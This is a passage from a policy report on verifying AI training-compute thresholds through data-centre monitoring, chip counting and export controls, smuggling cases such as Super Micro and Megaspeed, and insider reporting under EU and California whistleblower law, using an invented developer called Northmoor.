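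100 MW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

71,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day

It would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days and the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over four. Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents, would reach the EU threshold in about seven hours at the same utilisation.

The same calculation gives the smallest site that could finish a run in a given time:

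10^25 FLOP ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 3,250 chips

These chips need about 4.6 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes unreliable. The site would also have been far too small to require a cluster report under Executive Order 14110. With newer chips, at Abilene's ratio of power to speed, the same run would need about 2.6 megawatts for computing. The newer chips would fit in 18 racks, which would occupy about nine square metres of floor, not counting aisles and cooling equipment.

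The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues, as Sastry and colleagues do, that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. This is true of a site like Abilene, which takes two years to build and is visible from space throughout, but much less true near the EU threshold. A 5-megawatt AI data centre gives off as much heat as an ordinary data centre that draws the same power, so an analyst who saw the cooling units could not be sure what was inside. There are also many places to look. If the computing capacity missing from Epoch AI's map used power as efficiently as the capacity on it, it would need about 18 gigawatts, enough for several thousand 5-megawatt sites.

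The American thresholds are easier to enforce this way. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 46 megawatts of H100s, and a few of the sites on Epoch AI's map are no larger than that. But a fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce with each generation of chips, because the same run needs less power.

### Capacity and use

A data centre's size limits how much training it could have done. At 40 per cent utilisation, the complete Abilene site could do as much computation in 27 days as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. But the buildings would look the same from above whether the site was training a model or spending the whole year answering ChatGPT users.

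Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site or how much of it they use, because AI companies often keep their rental agreements secret. This may become harder to work out even at Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on a 900-megawatt site next door. A measurement of the whole area's heat or electricity use would then include two competing companies' machines.

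Heat shows that chips are busy, but not what they are doing. Data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, whatever the work. To tell training from inference, a verifier would need measurements from inside the site or from its power supply, such as those Kimpson and others tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require states to build special verification hardware and install it in the data centres.

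A map can still expose a false declaration about buildings. If Northmoor has declared one data centre and an image shows a second with 28 megawatts of cooling, Northmoor has to explain what the second is for. The regulator would then have to establish how Northmoor used it.

### What governments can add

Epoch AI works with commercial images and public records. A government can also use spies, bank reports and inspectors. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. They sorted them by how much cooperation each needs from the country under suspicion. Four of the methods could help to find or examine a data centre:

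| Method | Access needed | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | None | Cooling units, heat and deliveries of equipment | Underground or disguised sites |
| Energy monitoring | Grid data, if necessary through espionage, or measuring devices on the grid | Electricity use that known businesses do not explain | Sites with their own power plants |
| Financial intelligence | Reports from banks | Large purchases of AI hardware | Shell companies |
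| Inspections | The host country's consent | The number and type of chips, their logs and signs of tampering | Hardware that inspectors are not shown |

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging the most promising form of remote sensing for concealed sites, because the heat of so many chips is hard to mask. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. But nuclear inspectors usually look for specialised plants, while an AI data centre just above the EU threshold resembles thousands of ordinary buildings.

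Energy data could be more useful for small sites, since even 5 megawatts is a lot for a building that is supposed to be a warehouse. A regulator could order domestic electricity companies to report such customers, but a rival state would probably have to steal the data. In both cases the data would be incomplete for a site like Abilene, which gets part of its power from gas burned on the premises. Wasil and colleagues also suggest estimating a site's FLOP from its energy use, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Kimpson and colleagues' later measurements of energy per operation suggest that the estimate would be even rougher.

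Banks could flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they now report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and to the seizure of more than $100 million. Buying 3,250 H100s would cost tens of millions of dollars, enough to notice but not unusual for a cloud company. Customs records could show where the hardware went.

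Inspections provide the strongest evidence of the four, but most kinds help only at sites that the inspectors already know about. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, mainly to count weapons. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors check chips' serial numbers against a declared inventory, or station inspectors permanently at the largest sites. Looking for hidden clusters would require challenge inspections, like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let a state that suspects a violation demand a visit at short notice. The state would still need a reason to choose one building over another, and satellite images, electricity data and bank reports would be most useful for providing one.

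Wasil and colleagues chose the methods by reading the literature and talking informally to experts, but did not test any of them on a data centre. Their historical examples show that states and regulators have used such methods successfully for weapons and money. How well the methods would work for a cluster of a few thousand chips is unknown, and Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to hide a data centre and another tries to find it.

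### How many chips a state could hide

The most detailed public estimates of what a state could hide come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to keep all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group thinks the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most of these are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

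The remaining 1.5 per cent is close to the group's pessimistic case. The group gives an 80 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes China starts a year before the agreement and both sides are competent. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has only about 500,000, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

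The group's members disagreed about these numbers while writing and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They are fairly confident that an agreement would leave a hidden project with very little computing power compared with everyone else. They are less sure whether the United States would find the project after the project had acquired its chips. They think detection is very likely for a project of this size, but their scenario does not depend on it.

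A small share may be acceptable for their purpose, which is to find out whether a secret project could overtake the rest of the world. They calculate that this would take more than a decade with so few chips. A compute threshold is a much stricter test. At the speed assumed above, 500,000 H100-equivalents would pass the EU threshold in about 14 hours and the American thresholds in six days. An agreement that accounted for 99.75 per cent of the world's chips could therefore still miss hundreds of runs a year that a threshold was meant to cover.

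The estimates also use sales records to account for the chips that satellites are least likely to find. There is a good case for making those records the main method and images a supplement. Hidden data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at combining separate sites, so the size of any one building is a weaker guide to what its owner can train. Chips are also more closely tied to the activity the law is meant to control, since a building can be emptied or used for something else. But the records have to cover every chip, including those sold before anyone planned to track them. A satellite image of an undeclared site could reveal gaps in the records.

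### Several sites, one run

Developers can spread a training run over several sites, so an authority that looks only for large buildings could miss a run above the threshold. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that existing technical countermeasures are not enough to prevent this, and considers what regulators could do.

Rahman's main proposal is to require registration of clusters above a set amount of computing speed, memory or both. Training a large model takes a lot of memory as well as speed, so a rule that counted only speed would leave a gap. The strictest earlier proposal Rahman discusses would require registration above the equivalent of 16 H100s, the group size Parshall studied. Such a rule would cover every site large enough to matter for the EU threshold, but also many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with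 the most advanced models.

Rahman points out that an authority that found a small cluster might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger training run. A registration requirement would make enforcement easier because the authority could penalise the owner of an unregistered cluster without that proof, and then investigate what the chips had been doing.

An owner who intends to break the law will not register voluntarily, so Rahman would combine the cluster register with a chip register that records each chip's owner and any change of ownership. Training across several sites is less efficient, so it takes more chips and is harder to do without buying some that appear in the chip register. Rahman also recommends whistleblower programmes, challenge inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Monitoring internet traffic and limiting connection speeds would probably not work, and limits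 low enough to make a difference would also affect households.

The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely the authority is to find it. If inspectors, informants and bank reports together had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project in any month, they would have about a 26 per cent chance over six months and a 71 per cent chance over two years. A developer could finish sooner by using more chips, but it would have to buy, house and power them, and more people would know about the project.

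## Nvidia chips and export controls: counting chips from factory to data centre

A count of chips could show that 20,000 were missing even if nobody found Northmoor's second building. American export controls have tested this idea since October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The US government has legal power over Nvidia, the largest seller, and strong reasons to find out where its chips go. Smugglers still got about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

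### Why the factory is the easiest place to count

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers and joins the finished pieces to high-speed memory from a few other companies. Firms such as Super Micro then build the chips into servers, which cloud companies and other buyers install in data centres. Other leading designers also depend on TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks how many wafers and how much packaging and memory Nvidia and these designers use each quarter.

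A verifier with access to these companies' records could check them against each other. Each chip model needs a known amount of silicon and memory, so the suppliers' deliveries limit how many chips Nvidia could have made. Hiding a large batch at this stage would require several companies to falsify their records together.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

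Chips that China makes for itself would not appear in these records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. That amount hardly affects the market, but leaving it out would be a large error in a count that has to be accurate to a fraction of 1 per cent.

### The inventory balance

The calculation itself is a subtraction:

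chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips lost or retired − chips at known sites

The published figures are too rough for this count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The other 4 to 8 million were in lorries, warehouses and unfinished data centres. Unless somebody records where each of these chips is, up to 40 per cent of the stock will appear to be missing, when nearly all of those chips are waiting to be installed.

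The number of chips made is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it from revenue, prices and company statements, and most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about 2. Governments could demand exact production figures, which would remove most of this error.

Retired chips are a smaller correction to the count for now, because the industry sold most of its chips in the past two years. Epoch AI does not subtract them. A verifier would have to subtract them, and would want to see the retired chips, since an owner could report working ones as scrap.

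### How many chips went to China

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled. In one, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for doubtful cases, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

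The other method starts with sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and journalists have been able to interview the sellers. The researchers estimated that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and multiplied that number by the 200 to 12,000 chips each might sell in a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

Two earlier estimates came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from ChinaTalk.

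| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversions | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

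The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. None of the estimates can establish how much smuggling goes unnoticed, and different assumptions about that amount change the total several times over. Epoch AI's figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the November 2026 rule on remote access addresses.

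Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, because countries often record the origin of goods differently. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers, at the prices in the Super Micro case below, it would correspond to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

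C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in public records. It considers its total almost certainly too low because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in them.

### Super Micro and the replica servers

In March 2026 American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the alleged route ran through Taiwan and Southeast Asia.

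*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes an alleged scheme that worked because the paperwork looked plausible. Super Micro's books showed a sale of servers to a customer outside China, and brokers then moved the servers to China. The defendants allegedly kept fake replicas to show American inspectors, so an inspector who only counted servers would have found the expected number.

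The front company's size was a warning sign, at least in hindsight. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company could not have stored or used so many servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the company long before the charges became public. The indictment alleges that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and implies that most of the rest did too.

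On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case. They allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that orders were for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes Shao as an electronics executive. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the charges are unproven.

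Megaspeed had already attracted attention because of a gap in its chip inventory. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Some may have been in storage or awaiting installation, so Epoch AI allowed that none of them may have gone to China. In April 2026, Epoch AI also treated Megaspeed and Super Micro's front company as separate cases. If the new charges concern some of the same chips, its list of alleged diversions counts them twice.

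Both cases depended on comparing what a company bought with what it could house or show, because sales records alone would not have revealed either gap.

### Nvidia's position

In 2025 Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to PC Gamer. The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in the smuggling or knew of it. When Anthropic warned of smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales".

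By late 2026 Nvidia had changed its public position. On 30 November it announced an expansion of its export-control programme, in the same week that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). After the December charges, Nvidia said it was cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*).

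Nvidia has also built some of the technology a tracking system would need. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

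### Registers, resale reports and inspections

A chip register would start with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. The seller of any large order would report who bought which chips and where they were going, and an owner who resold or moved them would report that too. The previous owner would remain responsible for the chips until the new one confirmed delivery. Rahman has proposed a register along these lines. A regulator could then routinely compare a company's purchases with its floor space and power supply, rather than relying on journalists to do so.

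The register would contain false entries if both sides of a sale lied. In the Super Micro case, it would have listed the front company as the owner, so somebody also has to inspect the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that they stay there, but they would need the host's permission.

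Counting serial numbers is not enough if the owner knows when the inspectors are coming. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information that found smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. A random visit would leave less time for this. Inspectors could also make the chips run a calculation, which a replica server can't do.

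Customs officers can catch chips in transit. Malaysia began to require permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it had seized $12.2 million of servers that the shipper had declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). At the prices in the Super Micro case, that is about 700 H100-equivalents, or 0.1 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China by the end of 2025.

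### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also report its own position. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored in its hardware, and sends it back. The server measures the delay:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometres. Allowing for a faster radio link raises that limit to 150 kilometres, based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

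Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a message and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 450 kilometres from the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

Cables rarely run straight, and the equipment takes time to respond, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds as much as 100 kilometres of uncertainty in fibre. The method can therefore show which region a chip is in, and often which country, if the verifier has a server nearby. It is less useful close to a border. Taiwan is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its nearest point, so a verifier could be sure a chip was still in Taiwan only if the chip responded to a server there within about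 a millisecond.

An owner can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the key is nearby. A slow answer could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. The check also works only if the chip is switched on, is connected to the outside and still contains the key. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main weakness, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device in Johor to answer for a chip in China. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on the method.

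For finding undeclared training, whether a chip responds matters more than its measured distance. If Northmoor's two buildings were 30 kilometres apart, the signal delay would differ by at most 0.3 milliseconds, too little to reveal the second building. But the regulator would receive responses from 40,000 chips when Northmoor had declared 20,000. A regulator who contacted every chip each month would have a running inventory and could send inspectors to look for chips that had stopped responding.

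### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to use some of these methods. On 8 December 2026 congressional negotiators released a compromise text of the annual defence bill that includes it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which would restrict exports of chips and of the machines that make them. The bill still needed to go through the House Rules Committee on 9 December and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the Chip Security Act within days with support from both parties.

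The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. As far as practicable, the mechanism must allow reliable checks of whether somebody has diverted a chip. It can be software, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include location signals and inspections.

Supporters argue that the technology already exists and that smuggling shows the need for it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster's account of his talks with Nvidia weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but not that it is untested. A delay check that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a smuggler who has physical access to the chip and months to extract its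 key.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, objects that the Commerce Department could settle for "periodic" inspections, which give owners time to prepare. The replica servers and copied serial numbers support this objection. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait.

The Act would be less useful to a regulator checking training compute, because it covers exports and 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. An American developer could move chips from a declared building to an undeclared one without triggering the requirement. Chips exported before the requirement took effect would also seem to fall outside it, unless their owners moved them again.

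### What 1 per cent could do

One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000. At the realistic speed assumed for Northmoor, in 90 days they could perform

200,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 90 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is enough for 62 training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or six at the American threshold of 10^26.

| Share unaccounted for | H100-equivalents | Runs of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
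|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (Epoch AI's median for smuggling) | 660,000 | 205 | 20 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 62 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.016% | 3,200 | About 1 | 0 |

To rule out a single hidden run above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the count would have to leave fewer than about 3,200 chips unexplained, or one in 6,000. The limit for the American threshold is ten times higher, at 0.16 per cent. Both limits assume that a hidden run lasts no more than 90 days. Over a year, a developer would need only about 800 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP.

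The required precision also increases as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued through 2026, the world would have around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. One per cent of them could do about 155 runs at the EU threshold in 90 days. Ruling out even one such run would mean accounting for all but one chip in 16,000.

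The table overstates the danger if the missing chips are scattered. Sellers in China told reporters about orders of 200 to 300 chips, and 300 H100s would need more than two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, and each involves enough chips for dozens of 10^25 FLOP runs in 90 days. A verifier could reasonably tolerate many small losses if it investigated every missing batch of more than a few hundred chips and watched for buyers who combined smaller batches.

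A worldwide count is therefore unlikely to rule out an undeclared run near the EU threshold. It could put an upper limit on the size of a secret project, which may be what a rival state most wants to know. Counting precisely enough is much easier for a smaller group of chips. In a country with 200,000 H100-equivalents, a regulator could fail to account for 1.6 per cent of them and still rule out a hidden cluster able to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. For a company that had bought 40,000, as Northmoor did in the variant with two buildings, the margin would be 8 per cent, and the 20,000 chips in the undeclared building would be half the total.

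## Reporting by insiders: the EU directive and American law

A regulator could learn from a chip count that 20,000 of Northmoor's chips were missing, and an electrician who had worked in the second building could give the regulator its address. Employees can report training on chips that have no sensors, in buildings that nobody has mapped. They may also know what the company intended. Northmoor's logs could show that its figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP for model A was wrong, but the company could still say it had misread the European Commission's guidelines. An employee could rule out that excuse with an email in which a manager asked for a number below the threshold.

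### Who would know

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employee who would have information about each type of violation. For Northmoor's undeclared model B, they would include the following people:

| Person | What they might have seen | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | The model's settings and the amount of data | The compute, by the parameter method | Whether the company had declared the run |
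| Cluster operator | Records of which job used which chips, and when | The compute, by the hardware method | What the job was, if it had a misleading name |
| Finance or procurement employee | Invoices for chips, power and buildings | That a second site exists, and its rough size | What the chips did |
| Cloud company employee | The customer's bookings and network use | An upper limit on the compute | How much went into one model |
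| Building or maintenance contractor | Racks, cooling units and deliveries | Where the site is | What the chips did |
| Executive | Discussions of the threshold | That the company knew | Often the technical details |

Suppose the training engineer has seen that B has 250 billion parameters and that the company is training it on 20 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

6 × 250 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP

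The cluster operator's records show 20.8 million chip-hours for the whole run, which give the same total at the realistic speed assumed for Northmoor. This is a better concordance check than outsiders could make for Llama or DeepSeek-V3, because neither employee needs the two figures to agree and the engineer can confirm the number of tokens.

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. If each of n people has a chance q of reporting a violation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

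1 − (1 − q)^n

If 287 people know about a run and each has an assumed 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 94 per cent. If the company lets only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. Both figures treat the decisions as independent, which they are not in practice, because colleagues have signed the same contracts and fear the same managers. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such reporting would work, since that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

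Fewer people may also be involved as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but it would need people to do so, and they could report it too.

### A report to the AI Office

Clara, an invented engineer at Northmoor's Dublin office, is looking for spare chips when she notices that one job has occupied all 20,000 chips for five weeks. The job's settings show that training B will take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. B is not on the company's internal list of models it has notified to the Commission.

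Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's general whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of breaches of the Act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for a website about the AI Act, write that it explicitly covers such breaches from 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had to argue that the breach also fell under an area the directive already covered, such as product safety.

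To be protected, Clara needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the directive covers it. She doesn't have to prove a breach, and she keeps her protection even if the Commission finds none. This matters because Northmoor could argue that it owed no notice for a model it kept for internal research. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a model's use inside the company. But the directive also counts acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules as breaches, and it covers information about attempts to conceal breaches. If Northmoor had labelled B as research to avoid the notice, Clara would have a good argument that the directive covered her report.

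Clara could use Northmoor's own reporting channel first, but she may go directly to the authorities. The Commission opened a channel for the AI Act in November 2025. Through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, she can send documents in any EU language without giving her name, and then answer officials' questions through an anonymous inbox. Three staff members receive all the reports, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The AI Office has committed itself to confirming receipt within seven days and to reporting on its investigation within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, contributed to the channel's policies and calls them promising, but says it cannot verify how well they work in practice. (Koch founded AIWI.)

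### Keeping her name out of it

Under the directive, only authorised staff may learn who made a report, unless the person consents or the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. The same rule covers any other information that someone could use to work out who the person is, which is hard to protect in a case like this one. If only 20 people know about B and the AI Office writes to Northmoor asking about B by name, Northmoor could narrow its suspects to those 20.

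The AI Office could avoid this by using its power to make a broader request for information. It could ask Northmoor, and preferably several other developers at the same time, to list every run above 10^24 FLOP in the past year and give the total chip-hours of each cluster. An honest answer would include B without pointing to Clara. If Northmoor left B out, it would risk a fine for giving false information, and the officials would already know which records to ask for next.

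If Northmoor identifies Clara anyway, the directive forbids it to retaliate. The directive's examples of retaliation include dismissal, demotion, a pay cut, a bad reference and an industry blacklist. In court, Clara would have to show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court would presume that the harm was retaliation, and Northmoor would have to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Clara would have this protection even if she had reported anonymously.

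She also has some protection against being sued. B's size and training data are trade secrets, but she may disclose them if she reasonably believes that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach. She isn't liable for how she obtained her evidence unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, so copying a log she was allowed to read would be much safer than breaking into a colleague's account. Because an employer may detect screenshots on a work computer, Koivula and Koch advise photographing the screen with a personal phone that has its Wi-Fi turned off.

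### When she may go to the press

The directive protects people who go public in only a few situations. They are protected if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if the authorities did not take appropriate action within the three or six months allowed. People are also protected if they have good reason to expect retaliation or to think the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

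Clara could argue that Northmoor might delete B's logs. It would be harder to argue that a training run is an imminent danger just because it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. B's run takes 43 days, so even if she reported it to the AI Office on the first day, she could still be waiting for an answer long after it ended. A report is more likely to lead to a fine or new duties for Northmoor than to stop the run.

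The directive covers nearly everyone in the table above. It extends to contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former employees and job applicants. Northmoor's lawyers are an exception, because the directive leaves the rules on legal confidentiality in place. The directive also lets people report another organisation they deal with through work, so an employee of Northmoor's cloud company could report Northmoor. Erben and colleagues wanted protection for employees of both developers and cloud companies, and left it to the AI Office to judge whether the directive was enough.

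The directive works through laws that each member state has to pass, and Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found some of these laws covered too little or were too weak against retaliation. They also say that the directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. Someone at Northmoor's San Francisco headquarters could use the Commission's tool, but the directive would not protect her.

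### The same engineer in California

Suppose Clara works in San Francisco. California's AI safety law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. B used only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law doesn't cover it and Northmoor hasn't broken it. Clara could tell the AI Office that the company had broken the EU's rules, but California's general whistleblower law only protects reports of breaches of American laws. AIWI points out that she might get protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, if the company had also misled its shareholders. Otherwise she would depend on the AI Office to keep her name secret.

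A larger version of B, at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, would exceed California's threshold and keep Northmoor's cluster busy for about 174 days. A false compute figure would still not break the law by itself, because SB 53 does not require developers to state how much compute they used. When they release a model, they must publish details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

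Northmoor would break the law if it used the false figure to avoid these duties. It might also break the law if a statement about catastrophic risk was materially misleading because of that figure. Clara would therefore have to report the missing framework or the misleading statement, with the true compute figure as her evidence.

She may not count as a "covered employee" either. SB 53 limits that term to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster probably would not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow coverage to late amendments. According to an official analysis for the California Legislature, the changes included removing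 contractors from coverage and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the larger B would cost about $167 million to train, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.6 per cent of that cost.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It does not protect them if they go to the press. They can report a breach of the law, or a danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic" risk, which means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

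The general law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports to a government agency what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of state or federal law. Clara could rely on it to report that Northmoor had no safety framework for a model that needed one. But she would have to recognise that the missing framework was a breach of the law, which would be hard for an engineer who has found a large number in a log.

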